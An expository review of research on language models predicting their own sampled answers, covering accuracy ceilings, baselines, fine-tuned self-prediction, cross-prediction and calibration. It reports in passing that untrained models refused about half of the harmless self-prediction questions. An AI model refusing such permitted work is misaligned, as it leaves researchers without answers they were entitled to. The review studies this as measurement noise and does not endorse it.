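# Language models predicting their own sampled choices in advance

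## What self-prediction experiments measure and how chance limits the score

Self-prediction experiments test what a language model can report about itself. Researchers describe a prompt to the model and ask what its answer would be like, such as which of two options it would pick, which letter its answer would contain, or whether it would refuse. Then they run the prompt and compare. These experiments have multiplied since 2024, partly to find out whether a model's account of its own behaviour is reliable. As Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves*, behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a deployed model may meet, so developers may want to fall back on that account.

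Language models choose their answers partly at random, so the same prompt can yield "cat" on one run and "bear" on the next. No predictor, including the model itself, can reliably predict a random draw before it happens. A score of 70% might therefore be mediocre, or it might be the best that any predictor could get. Telling which requires knowing where the randomness comes in.

### From a prompt to an answer

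A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the process in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

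Take the prompt "Name an animal", and suppose that only three word-pieces have any real chance of coming next. "Cat" has a score of 1.79, "bear" 1.10 and "bat" 0. Raising e to those powers gives 6, 3 and 1, near enough, and dividing by the total of 10 gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. (Real animals may take more than one word-piece each; here they take one.)

Under controlled conditions, the same prompt gives the same scores every time. Chance enters only at the next step, sampling, in which a program called the decoder picks one word-piece according to the probabilities. The decoder generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks "cat" if the number is below 0.6, "bear" if it is from 0.6 to 0.9, and "bat" if it is above 0.9.

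The temperature setting makes this draw more or less random. The decoder divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the scores double, which squares the 6, 3 and 1 to 36, 9 and 1, and "cat" rises to 78%. At 2 the scores halve and "cat" falls to 47%. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so programs instead always take the word-piece with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Even greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable on a commercial service, because the service processes requests in varying batches and tiny numerical differences can decide a near tie.

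For longer answers, the decoder adds each chosen word-piece to the text, and the model computes new scores before the decoder picks the next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the pieces before it, as Aboulalaâ (2026) sets out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Because each piece depends on the earlier ones, one different draw near the beginning can change the rest of the answer.

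Greedy decoding (temperature 0) usually gives a model's most likely answer, but researchers can't assume that it does. Suppose a model begins with "black" 60% of the time, follows it equally often with "bear" or "bird", and says "cat" the other 40%. At temperature 0 it will name a black animal, although "black bear" and "black bird" each have a probability of only 30% and "cat" has 40%.

### The experiment step by step

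In the basic design, researchers ask a model a hypothetical question, such as "If someone asked you to name an animal, what would be the second letter of your answer?" The model replies with a letter. In a separate conversation, the researchers give it the prompt "Name an animal" and check whether the second letter of its answer matches the prediction.

The two conversations have to be separate. If the model had just written "a" as its prediction, that "a" would be part of the text it was continuing, and it could produce an animal to fit. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, uses the same design for refusals. He shows a model a request on a sensitive topic and asks whether it will refuse and how confident it is, then presents the same request in a fresh conversation. These responses are free text, with no second letter to look up, so he sorts each into one of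 four classes, from full refusal to full compliance, and merges the classes into "refused" and "complied" before comparing them with the predictions.

Asking a model for the second letter of the animal it would name tests self-knowledge better than asking for the animal itself. A model asked "what would you say if someone asked you for an animal?" can answer as if it had simply been asked for an animal. It would then produce "cat" about as often as before, and the match would show little about self-knowledge. Predicting a property of the answer takes an extra step. Researchers often also forbid the model to reason in writing before it predicts, so that it cannot write out the answer and read the property from it. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) do both, asking a model for, say, the third word of the answer it would give and telling it not to think step by step.

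A match between prediction and answer still has several possible explanations. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) lists three: the model may have some access to its own workings, it may be using cues in the prompt, or it may know how language models generally behave. Researchers usually tell these apart with cross-prediction. They ask a second model the hypothetical question about the first and score its predictions against the first model's actual answers. If the second model does just as well, the first didn't need inside information to succeed. If the first model does better, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an equally capable model with the same evidence lacks. The definition requires equal capability and evidence because a weak or badly informed second model would do worse anyway.

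### Which answer the model has to predict

When a model draws its answers at random, researchers can mean at least three things by "the actual answer," and each defines a different task.

Experimenters who ask a model to predict its answer may mean its answer at temperature 0. Naphade and colleagues state this in the question, asking for the word the model would output when answering "normally (at temperature 0)". In the animal example that answer is "cat", the letter is "a", and a model with perfect self-knowledge would be right every time, apart from occasional near ties.

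An experiment may ask a model to predict one sampled answer, produced by running the prompt once at a temperature above 0. Even a model that predicts its own probabilities exactly will sometimes miss, because the decoder may draw a different answer from the one the model predicted.

Experimenters may instead ask a model to predict how often it will give each answer over many samples. The correct prediction is then a set of probabilities, such as 70% for "a" and 30% for "e", and the experiment measures calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. In a task of this sort from Zeng and colleagues, a model gave a probability of 92% that its code would call one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of five sampled programs did. They score such a prediction as 1 minus the squared error, here 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)², or about 0.48.

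A frequency target removes the luck of a single draw from the score, but estimating the frequency from a limited number of runs adds noise. If the true share of "a" is 70%, the share in ten runs has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and the share in a hundred runs has one of nearly 5. Blandfort and Pawar account for this noise by computing what they call a noise ceiling. They measure how often a model does something under each of many conditions and score predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. They then simulate the measurement noise to estimate the correlation a perfect predictor would reach. They drop cases where the measurements are too noisy to rank the conditions. Without the ceiling, they write, a low correlation could mean a bad predictor or simply "that there is nothing measurable to predict".

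### Two ceilings for one sampled answer

The ceiling for predicting one sampled answer can be derived with a little algebra, without simulation. Suppose the model gives answer i with probability p_i and a predictor names it with probability q_i. The actual answer comes from a separate run with its own random numbers, so the two choices are independent, and the probability that both are answer i is q_i × p_i. Summing over all answers gives the probability that the prediction is right, Σq_i p_i.

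That sum is a weighted average of the p_i, so it can't be larger than the largest p_i. The best policy is therefore to name the most likely answer every time, which is right with probability max p_i. Even with full knowledge of the model, no predictor can do better on average unless it has access to the random numbers used in sampling.

A predictor might instead draw its prediction from the model's own distribution. Then q_i equals p_i, and the chance of being right is Σp_i². This is never higher than max p_i, and equals it only if one answer is certain or all the possible answers are equally likely.

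In the animal example, "cat" and "bat" share the second letter "a", so the letter is "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. A model with perfect self-knowledge that always names the most likely letter scores 70%. If it instead samples its prediction from these probabilities, it scores 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. When predicting the whole animal, these strategies score only 60% and 46%, because "cat" and "bat" count as different answers.

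*Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard task, in which one button wins on 70% of trials and another on 30%. Always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time. Pressing each button in proportion to how often it wins succeeds only 58% of the time, but adults have a well-documented tendency to do this in simple two-choice tasks.

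A language model may guess in proportion to its answer probabilities simply because of the experimenter's settings. Suppose a model answers "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30% of the time, and assigns the same probabilities to its predictions. If the researchers sample the prediction at temperature 0, it is always "a" and the model scores 70%. If they sample it at temperature 1, it is "a" only 70% of the time, and the score drops to 58% even though the model's self-knowledge is the same.

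The sum Σp_i² is also the probability that two runs of the same prompt produce the same choice. Researchers can measure this probability, called the rerun agreement, by running the prompt twice, without knowing any of the p_i.

Temperature changes both ceilings. The table shows the results of applying the softmax to the three animals at four temperatures. The last column is for a prediction drawn from the same distribution as the answer.

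| Temperature of the actual run | "cat" | "bear" | "bat" | Second letter is "a" | Best score, naming the likeliest letter | Score when sampling the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 80% | 80% | 69% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 67% | 67% | 55% |

Two experiments on the same model at different temperatures or with different prompts can therefore produce quite different accuracies, even if the model predicts itself equally well in both. Gondil discusses requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and notes that "variable behavior is inherently harder to predict". max p_i measures that difficulty.

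Researchers can raise the highest expected score by running the prompt several times and treating the most common result as the actual answer, as Zeng and colleagues do for many of their cases. If the model answers "a" 70% of the time, "a" is the most common letter in five runs about 84% of the time, so a predictor that always says "a" scores about 84%. More runs bring this closer to 100%. However, the model then has to predict its usual answer rather than a single sampled one, and a prompt where its answers split 55 to 45 counts the same as one where it always gives the same answer.

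A model can also lose points through a real error that has nothing to do with chance, by predicting a property of its most likely answer rather than the most likely property. If the model in the example instead says "cat" 40% of the time, "bear" 35% and "deer" 25%, "cat" is still its most likely animal, but the most likely second letter is now "e", at 60%. A model that in effect picks its most likely animal and reads off the second letter will predict "a" and be right only 40% of the time. Perfect self-prediction of a property requires adding up the probabilities of every answer that shares it.

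### The floor under the score

Knowing the ceiling is not enough to interpret a score. Zeng and colleagues describe a case where a high score is uninformative. A model is asked whether a small change to a prompt would change its answer. If such changes alter its answers only 5% of the time, the model can score 95% by always saying "no", without knowing anything about any particular prompt.

The most-common-answer baseline is the score a predictor would get by always guessing the most common answer across all prompts of a type. It is a floor because reaching it takes no knowledge of how the model responds to individual prompts. Zeng and colleagues subtract a baseline of this kind, which they call a dummy predictor, from the raw score and name the difference "skill". A skill of 0 means that the model did no better than the dummy predictor, and a negative skill means that it did worse. Skill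 does not adjust for the highest achievable score, so a skill of 0.1 can be nearly all of the possible improvement over the baseline or a small part of it.

On a single prompt, always guessing the most likely answer scores as high as perfect self-knowledge. For the animal, always guessing "a" and perfect self-knowledge both score 70%, so an experiment with that prompt alone could not detect self-knowledge. The two scores differ only when the most likely answer varies from prompt to prompt.

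Suppose the model answers a second prompt, "Name a fruit", with "pear" 50% of the time, "peach" 30% and "mango" 20%. The second letter is then "e" 80% of the time and "a" 20%. Over the two prompts together, "e" is the most common letter, at 55%, so the baseline is 55%. A perfect self-predictor that names the most likely letter for each prompt scores 70% on the animal and 80% on the fruit, or 75% on average. One that samples its predictions scores 58% and 68%, or 63% on average. A self-predictor can therefore beat the baseline by at most 20 percentage points.

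Now suppose a model scores 63% on a long run of such pairs. On its face that is poor, with more than a third of the predictions wrong. But a model with perfect self-knowledge whose predictions the decoder samples would score exactly that, and so might a model with patchy self-knowledge that always names its best guess. The raw accuracy cannot separate the two. Running the hypothetical question at temperature 0 would help, and so would asking for probabilities in place of a single letter. (In a short experiment a model can also beat the ceiling by luck, since the ceiling is an average over many draws.)

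In cross-prediction, where a second model predicts the answers of the model under test, the ceiling is the same for both models because it depends only on the tested model's answers. Their scores are directly comparable as long as the researchers collect both sets of predictions at the same temperature. Scores for how well two models predict themselves are harder to compare, because the model with less variable answers has a higher ceiling and can score higher even if its self-knowledge is no better.

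## Models fine-tuned to predict their own answers

Researchers had language models predict whether their answers would be right before they had them predict what those answers would look like. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate how likely they were to answer a given question correctly. Using a form of cross-prediction, they also found some evidence that a model was better calibrated about its own knowledge than a second model trained on the same data.

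In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the term hypothetical consistency for a model's ability to predict what it would output in some other context. The versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 that they tested did poorly at it. Laine and colleagues (2024) included a similar task, in which a model predicts a token that it would itself produce, in the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what a model can tell about itself and its circumstances. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did somewhat well at predicting their own outputs. When models had to predict which of two equally applicable rules they would follow, all of them scored barely above chance.

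Chen, Laine and their colleagues tested models as the developers had released them. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned their models, which means they trained the finished models further on new examples, in this case questions about the model's own answers. The paper came out in October 2024, and a revised version (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the same main figures and several more controls. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Llama 70B from Meta. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracies are for models much less capable than those of late 2026.

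### How the training worked

The researchers first collected each model's actual answers to ordinary prompts at temperature 0. One prompt lists three countries, "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and asks for the next. If the model answers "Togo", the training example is a hypothetical question that quotes the prompt and asks for the second character of the model's response, followed by the correct reply, "o". The example does not include the word "Togo".

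The properties the model had to predict included the first, second or third character of its answer, the first, second or third word, whether the answer starts with a vowel, and whether a number is even or odd. For multiple-choice questions, the model had to predict whether its choice would be among certain options, such as "either B or D". For questions with an ethical side, it had to predict whether it would take a described stance. One prompt contains a proposal for a large price increase and the possible replies "Let's do it!" and "That's unfair to our customers", and the hypothetical question is whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option.

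The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 examples, using each example only once to limit memorisation. The examples came from six datasets: sentences from Wikipedia to complete, sequences of countries, sequences of colours, school science questions, and two sets of dilemmas about wealth and power. The researchers then tested the models on six other datasets with new topics but mostly familiar formats: sentences from stories, sequences of animals, sequences of English words, exam questions from many subjects, and dilemmas about short-term reward and about survival. For example, a model that had learned to predict the second letter of the country it would name next had to do the same for animals. The models had to predict without writing out their reasoning.

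### What training added

After fine-tuning, accuracy on the six held-out datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 70B and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. Before training, the models did about as well as the most-common-answer baseline, which the researchers computed separately for each model, dataset and property.

The size of the rise overstates how much self-knowledge the training added. Untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, for example by replying that a language model cannot predict what it would have said, or else answered in the wrong form. The researchers counted these replies as wrong. A model that gives no usable reply to half of the questions can't score above 50% however well it could predict itself. The fine-tuned models complied with most requests, so some of the improvement came from learning to answer at all.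 (If the actual answer was unusable, the researchers dropped the prompt.)

The averages also hide large differences between properties. The table gives accuracies on held-out datasets for a selection of them.

| Property of the answer | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama 70B before | Llama 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% | 28.4% | 67.3% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
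| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 47.6% |
| Even or odd | 40.4% | 60.7% | 57.7% | 63.2% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Ethical stance | 78.0% | 86.8% | 60.4% | 72.7% |
| Among given options | 77.5% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.3% |

The highest scores are on yes-or-no properties, where random guessing would be right half the time. The clearest gains are on the second character, where accuracy rose from under 20% to nearly 50%, and on Llama's first word. Neither model learned to predict its third word, and GPT-4o did not beat the baseline on it.

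The targets were answers at temperature 0, so a model with perfect self-knowledge should have scored close to 100%. It would have missed a few because commercial services do not always repeat an answer even at that setting. Binder acknowledged in an online discussion of the work that this limits how accurate self-prediction can be, and wrote that the team tried to account for it by sampling repeatedly.

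The ICLR paper explains how the researchers handled refusals but doesn't report how often the models repeat an answer when rerun, so the exact upper limit on prediction accuracy is unknown. Chance alone could explain GPT-4o's errors only if the relevant letter, word or choice changed on about half of all reruns at temperature 0. That is implausible, so most of the shortfall must be real prediction error.

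### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

A score of 49% could still show privileged access if no other model could predict the answers as well. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a second model on the first one's answers. GPT-4o, for example, was trained on the same number and mix of questions about Llama as Llama was.

Fine-tuning complicates this design because it also changes how a model answers ordinary prompts. A Llama that has trained on 30,000 facts about itself no longer gives quite the answers those facts describe. Binder and colleagues therefore scored both predictors against the answers of the fine-tuned Llama, and they trained GPT-4o on those new answers too. Llama had learned from the answers of its earlier self. If anything, this gave GPT-4o a slight advantage. (Blandfort and Pawar, who measured such drift in a later experiment, likewise argue for scoring a tuned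 model against its own newly collected behaviour.)

GPT-4o still predicted Llama's answers much less accurately than Llama did, at 31.8% against 48.5%. Llama's lead can't come from general ability, because GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted them with 36.6%. GPT-4 predicted its own answers with 48.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted them with 34.9%. Randomness in the answers can't explain these gaps, because it limits both predictors equally.

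Even with more training data, GPT-4o predicted other models less accurately than they predicted themselves. The researchers trained it on between 1,000 and 30,000 examples of Llama's behaviour. Its accuracy rose from 30.8% at 1,000 examples to 34.7% at 5,000 and 35.2% at 10,000, then stopped improving. On GPT-4's behaviour it levelled off at 36.2%. These figures are slightly higher than GPT-4o's scores in the main comparisons, but still 13 points below Llama's and GPT-4's accuracy at predicting themselves. Binder wrote that in earlier, unpublished runs, self-prediction accuracy also stopped rising beyond a certain amount of data. He took this as a sign that the training mostly brings out an ability the model already has.

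The wording of the questions might also have lowered the cross-trained model's score. In the original experiment, it received the same questions as the self-trained model, with the same "you", although the right answers described another model. Binder conceded this possibility in the online discussion and said the team had not tested it. For the ICLR version, the researchers replaced "you" with "another model" in GPT-4o's training prompts about GPT-4. GPT-4o's accuracy went from 34.9% to 35.7%, still far below GPT-4's 48.6% in predicting its own answers.

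Another possible explanation is that the models follow simple rules, such as repeating the last item in a list. Binder and colleagues argue that another, more capable model would have learned such a rule from the examples, which would have eliminated the self-prediction advantage.

The ICLR version also includes a grid showing how well the predictions of every model, trained or untrained, match the answers of every other, with all tasks and properties combined. The grid suggests why the rivals stopped improving. After training on Llama's answers, GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 32% of the time and its own 42% of the time, although it had not been trained to predict itself. Llama trained on GPT-4o's answers matched GPT-4o 37% of the time and itself 45%, and GPT-4o trained on GPT-4's answers matched GPT-4 38% of the time and itself 47%.

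Fine-tuning seems to have taught these models to work out their own answer to the quoted prompt and report a property of it, even when the training examples came from another model. A cross-trained model would have to learn to replace its own answer with the other model's, and 30,000 examples did not teach it that.

The self-trained models also fit this reading, at least in part. The self-trained GPT-4o's predictions matched its own new answers 50% of the time and the original GPT-4o's answers, which it had trained on, 40% of the time. For GPT-4 the figures were 52% and 39%. Llama's predictions matched both equally often, at 49%. A later study, *Introspective Coupling* (2026), also found that models predicted their own changed behaviour better than the behaviour in their training examples.

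How much the advantage proves depends on what counts as a fair comparison. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes the criterion as a predictive advantage over an "equally informed external model". GPT-4o did not have all of Llama's training data, but Binder and colleagues say they assumed that thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour would be roughly equivalent. That assumption is reasonable for a property like a preference for wealth, which shows across many examples, but weaker for the second letter of the next animal, since the examples reveal little about how Llama will respond to a new list. A sceptic can also object that any model resembles itself more than it resembles another, which later researchers tried to address with stricter comparisons.

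### Learning the spread from single answers

Each training example had a single correct reply, taken from the model's answer at temperature 0. Binder and colleagues tested whether the trained models had also learned how much their answers vary at temperature 1.

For each of 1,000 held-out prompts, the researchers ran the ordinary prompt 20 times and the hypothetical question 20 times at temperature 1. This produced two frequencies for every property. For instance, the second letter of the animal might be "a" in 14 of the 20 actual answers and in 12 of the 20 predictions. The models never stated a probability, so the researchers estimated it from the repeated predictions.

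To score how well the predicted frequencies matched the actual ones, the researchers adapted mean absolute deviation (MAD). They added up the frequencies of all answers that share a property, so "cat" and "bat" both count towards "a" as the second letter. They then sorted the results into equal-sized bins by how often the property occurred in the actual answers, and found the gap between the average actual and average predicted frequency in each bin. The MAD is the average of these gaps in percentage points, so a lower figure means better calibration.

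Llama's MAD in predicting the second letter of the next animal fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it trained on its own answers, but only to 21.3 after cross-training. The pattern held for GPT-4o on all four reported properties, but for Llama on only some of them.

| Model predicted | Property | Untrained | Cross-trained | Self-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | First word | 20.6 | 22.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | Second character | 18.3 | 20.9 | 12.5 |
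| GPT-4o | Ethical stance | 45.6 | 42.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | Among given options | 26.4 | 18.0 | 11.9 |
| Llama 70B | First word | 23.4 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama 70B | Second character | 23.0 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| Llama 70B | Ethical stance | 24.8 | 19.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama 70B | Among given options | 14.0 | 17.0 | 12.9 |

These results are surprising because the training examples contain no information about the spread of the model's answers. In the earlier animal example, "cat" has a probability of only 60%, but the model always gives it at temperature 0, so the correct reply in training is always "a". A model that learned this task perfectly would predict "a" 20 times out of 20 and be badly calibrated, because "a" occurs in only 70% of its actual answers. The training therefore rewarded overconfidence, but the predictions still spread out roughly as the answers do.

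Some of the spread could come from ordinary uncertainty about which answer is most likely. A predictor with this uncertainty will hedge most on prompts where the top two answers are close, which is also where the actual answers vary the most. The cross-trained models could have hedged in the same way, but on most properties their calibration barely improved or got worse. Hedging on the right prompts requires information about where the model's own choices are close, which the cross-trained models apparently lacked.

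The researchers also found that the predictions tracked the second and third most likely answers. For Llama, the MAD was 12.3 on the most likely answer, 3.5 on the second and 3.4 on the third. GPT-4o predicted its most likely answer poorly, with a MAD of 22.1, and its figures for the second and third were 4.5 and 3.8. The low figures for the second and third answers are less impressive than they look, because the probabilities of those answers can't exceed one half and one third, which leaves a predictor less room for error.

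Even a perfect self-predictor would not get a MAD of 0, because frequencies measured from only 20 runs per prompt are noisy. When researchers sort prompts by observed frequency, some land in the extreme bins partly by chance, so correct predictions for those bins look wrong by a few points. Llama's MAD of 3.1 on its first word may therefore be about as good as the test allows.

### When the behaviour changes

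If a model had only memorised facts about itself during fine-tuning, its predictions should become outdated when its behaviour changes. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own answers and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 ordinary prompts, none of them hypothetical questions, with answers by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts, and the researchers asked it to predict its answers to held-out prompts where the answer had changed.

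The model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The largest differences were on the yes-or-no properties. On ethical stance, 76.0% of the predictions matched the new behaviour and 24.0% the old, well above the 50% expected from random guessing. These two figures add up to 100% because the test used only prompts where the answer had flipped, so any prediction that missed the new answer matched the old one. The differences were smaller on the first word, where 43.6% matched the new behaviour and 22.5% the old, and on the third character, where the figures were 24.9% and 18.3%.

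GPT-4's predictions also matched its new behaviour more often than its old, by 33.6% to 12.2%. Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour more often when averaged over all properties, by 30.4% to 19.5%, but on the multiple-choice property they matched its old behaviour more often, by 69.6% to 30.4%.

The second round of training also had to be small, because with more than 1,000 examples the models began to lose the ability to predict their own answers. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce this effect, but the researchers left them out to keep the experiment simple.

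Fine-tuning can make a model's answers less varied, an effect known as mode collapse. If the changed GPT-4o began most of its answers with the same word, it could predict its first word more easily without any gain in self-knowledge. To correct for this, the researchers discarded some of the test answers until the old and new behaviour had similar entropy (a measure of variety) and always guessing the most common answer scored equally well on both. On this balanced set, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 36.3% of the time and its old behaviour 21.3% of the time, almost the same as before the correction.

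The experiment rules out the idea that GPT-4o was repeating stored facts about its earlier answers. It is weaker evidence of privileged access than the cross-prediction test, and Binder and colleagues call it indirect, because it compares one model's predictions of two targets instead of two models' predictions of one target. They argue that another model with the same training data would be unlikely to shift in the same way on new prompts.

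### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a mechanism they call self-simulation explains these results, but they did not look inside the models to check. A language model computes each token by passing the text through many layers in sequence. Suppose a model is asked for the second character of the reply it would give if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". On their account, the earlier layers work out the word the model would have written, "Fuji", and later layers take its second letter, "u", before the model writes anything.

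Several of the findings are consistent with the model simulating its own answers. If it internally computes the probabilities of its possible answers and converts them into probabilities of letters, its predictions will be calibrated automatically. If its behaviour changed, its predictions would change too, because the same layers would produce both the new answers and the simulated ones. Models trained on another model's answers would also still tend to predict their own.

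Accuracy also falls in the way one would expect if simulation gets harder with distance. The self-trained GPT-4o predicted the first character of its answer 58.4% of the time, the second 49.3% and the third 38.7%. For words the fall was much steeper, from 61.6% for the first to 15.1% for the second and 8.6% for the third. To predict its second word, a model would have to work out the first and then the second in one go. (Later words also have more possible values, which makes them harder to guess, but at temperature 0 they are no harder for a model that can fully simulate itself.)

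Binder reported in the online discussion that models score much higher when they only have to reproduce the answer they would give. GPT-3.5 could do that fairly well but struggled to extract a property from the answer.

Whether self-simulation counts as introspection depends partly on the definition. Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from the training data, and a model that privately runs the prompt and reports on the result would meet that definition. Binder compares it with a person who imagines the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever sacrifices one person to save several, and learns something about their own values by noticing whether they would pull it. The comparison works better for some properties than for others. A model's prediction that it would choose the wealth-seeking option reveals something about its character,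 but its prediction that the second letter of its answer would be "o", as in "Togo", reveals very little.

The 2026 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets this and related work as showing that models model themselves better than other models can because of privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but not as demonstrating that they are explicitly aware of their own processing. Self-simulation doesn't require such awareness, since a model can run its usual computation and report the output without representing how it got there.

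### Where self-prediction failed

The published averages cover only properties that the models had some success predicting. In earlier experiments, the researchers also asked models to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of an answer, and whether a film review would be positive or negative. Most models failed to beat the most-common-answer baseline on these. The researchers left them out of the main evaluation because a property that no model can predict can't reveal whether a model predicts itself better than other models predict it. That is sensible for measuring the advantage, but it means that 49% is not an estimate of how well GPT-4o could predict its behaviour in general.

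Their explanation is that such properties depend on a long stretch of text, which the model would have to simulate before writing its first token. This fits the story character, whose name might come dozens of words into the story, but it fits the film review less well. A person who dislikes violent films can predict that they would give one a bad review without composing the review, and a model with a general picture of its own tastes should be able to do the same.

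In the "Are you sure?" test, a model answers a multiple-choice question and then predicts whether it would change its answer if the user expressed doubt. Most models also failed to beat the most-common-answer baseline on this test.

Binder and colleagues also tested whether self-prediction training helped GPT-4o with three tasks: detecting whether a suggested opinion had swayed it, predicting whether being asked "Are you sure?" would sway it, and predicting whether its answer to a question would be correct. They compared the original GPT-4o, the version trained on self-prediction, and a control trained on similar tasks that it could solve from worked examples in the prompt, without any self-knowledge. All nine scores were between 47% and 55%, and self-prediction training made no significant difference.

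GPT-3.5 was the weakest of the four models. Its advantage over other models in predicting its own answers was only 0.8 percentage points on the held-out datasets. On the datasets it had trained on, more capable models predicted it better than it predicted itself. Training also lowered its accuracy at predicting whether its number would be even or odd, from 60.4% to 45.9%. Binder and colleagues attribute its weakness to properties such as the second character of its answer, which it predicted with 32.3% accuracy after training, compared with nearly 50% for the larger models. A model that can't extract a letter from a word it hasn't written will seem to lack self-knowledge even if it knows what it would answer.

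The training also did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. GPT-4o's overall score on the Situational Awareness Dataset was 0.47 before self-prediction training and 0.48 after it, and the control model scored 0.49. The training brought no consistent improvement on tests of whether copies of a model can coordinate without communicating. The exception was the dataset's token-prediction task, the one most like the self-prediction training, where GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.41 while the control model stayed at 0.26.

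## Whether the advantage survives stricter comparisons

Llama predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o did, even after GPT-4o had trained on thousands of those answers. But the two models come from different companies and learned from different data, so a model much more like Llama might have predicted Llama's answers just as well without any inside information. A commenter in the online discussion of the experiments by Binder and colleagues made this point with an analogy. If someone randomly splits a dataset in half and fits a linear regression (a straight line) and a logistic regression (an S-shaped curve) to each half, the two straight lines may agree with each other better than either agrees with an S-shaped curve. They would agree because they are the same kind of model fitted to similar data, not because linear regression can look inside itself.

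Another commenter applied the same idea to the fine-tuning, suggesting that it may only have taught the models to ignore the words "if you were asked". A model would then treat a question about the third letter of its answer as a question about the third letter of the next country in the list. It would be right because it would produce the same country both times, while a rival model that produced a different country would be wrong. On this account, the fine-tuning would have taught the model nothing about itself.

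The researchers replied that models don't automatically predict themselves better than other models do. Before fine-tuning, Llama 70B predicted GPT-3.5's answers better than GPT-3.5 did, and GPT-4 predicted its own answers only a little better than other models did. They also pointed to the plateau in GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting other models. Neither point settles the matter. Models that haven't been fine-tuned may fail because the question is odd, and GPT-4o didn't acquire Llama's habits from examples of Llama's answers. The researchers were less concerned by the objection that the models answer a rephrased question, which is close to their own idea of self-simulation. They thought a model shows at least a minimal form of introspection if it reliably predicts its own answers where other models would answer differently.

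That left a question for experiment: does a model predict itself better than a nearly identical model does?

### Comparing a model with its near twin

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this without fine-tuning on 21 models. The models come from four families (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral) and have between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. All have downloadable weights, because the tests needed the probabilities each model computes, which most commercial services don't reveal.

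Their first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". They measured each model's preference between the two sentences in two ways:

- **The direct preference** comes from the probability the model gives to each sentence as a string of words. The researchers took the logarithm of each probability and subtracted one from the other. If the model makes the "are" sentence 20 times as probable, the difference is log 20, or about 3. This is the ground truth, since it describes what the model is actually inclined to write.
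- **The stated preference** comes from asking the model, for instance, "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and offering the options 1 and 2. The researchers took the same difference between the log probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". They used eight wordings and, where a question showed both sentences, averaged over the two possible orders.

Neither measurement involves sampling, so the luck of the draw can't lower the scores.

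If a model can access its own probabilities, its stated preferences should track them more closely than they track another model's probabilities. The researchers therefore correlated each model's stated preferences with every model's direct preferences, including its own.

The researchers also recorded how closely related the models in each pairing were. A model's closest relative, other than itself, is a seed variant, which has the same design but a different random starting point or order of training data. Next come the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, then other members of the same family, then unrelated models. The researchers also measured similarity by correlating the two models' direct preferences. If a model has privileged access, pairing it with itself should produce a larger gain than similarity predicts.

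The models judged grammar well both when asked and by the probabilities they assigned to sentences, so they evidently understood the questions, but the two measures agreed only weakly. The researchers focused on 294 sentence pairs over which at least 5% of the models disagreed. On these, the correlation between a model's stated preferences and its probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Stated preferences did not correlate significantly better with the model's own probabilities than with those of its seed variants, its base or instruction-tuned version, or other members of its family. The correlation with unrelated models was lower, but only by 0.03.

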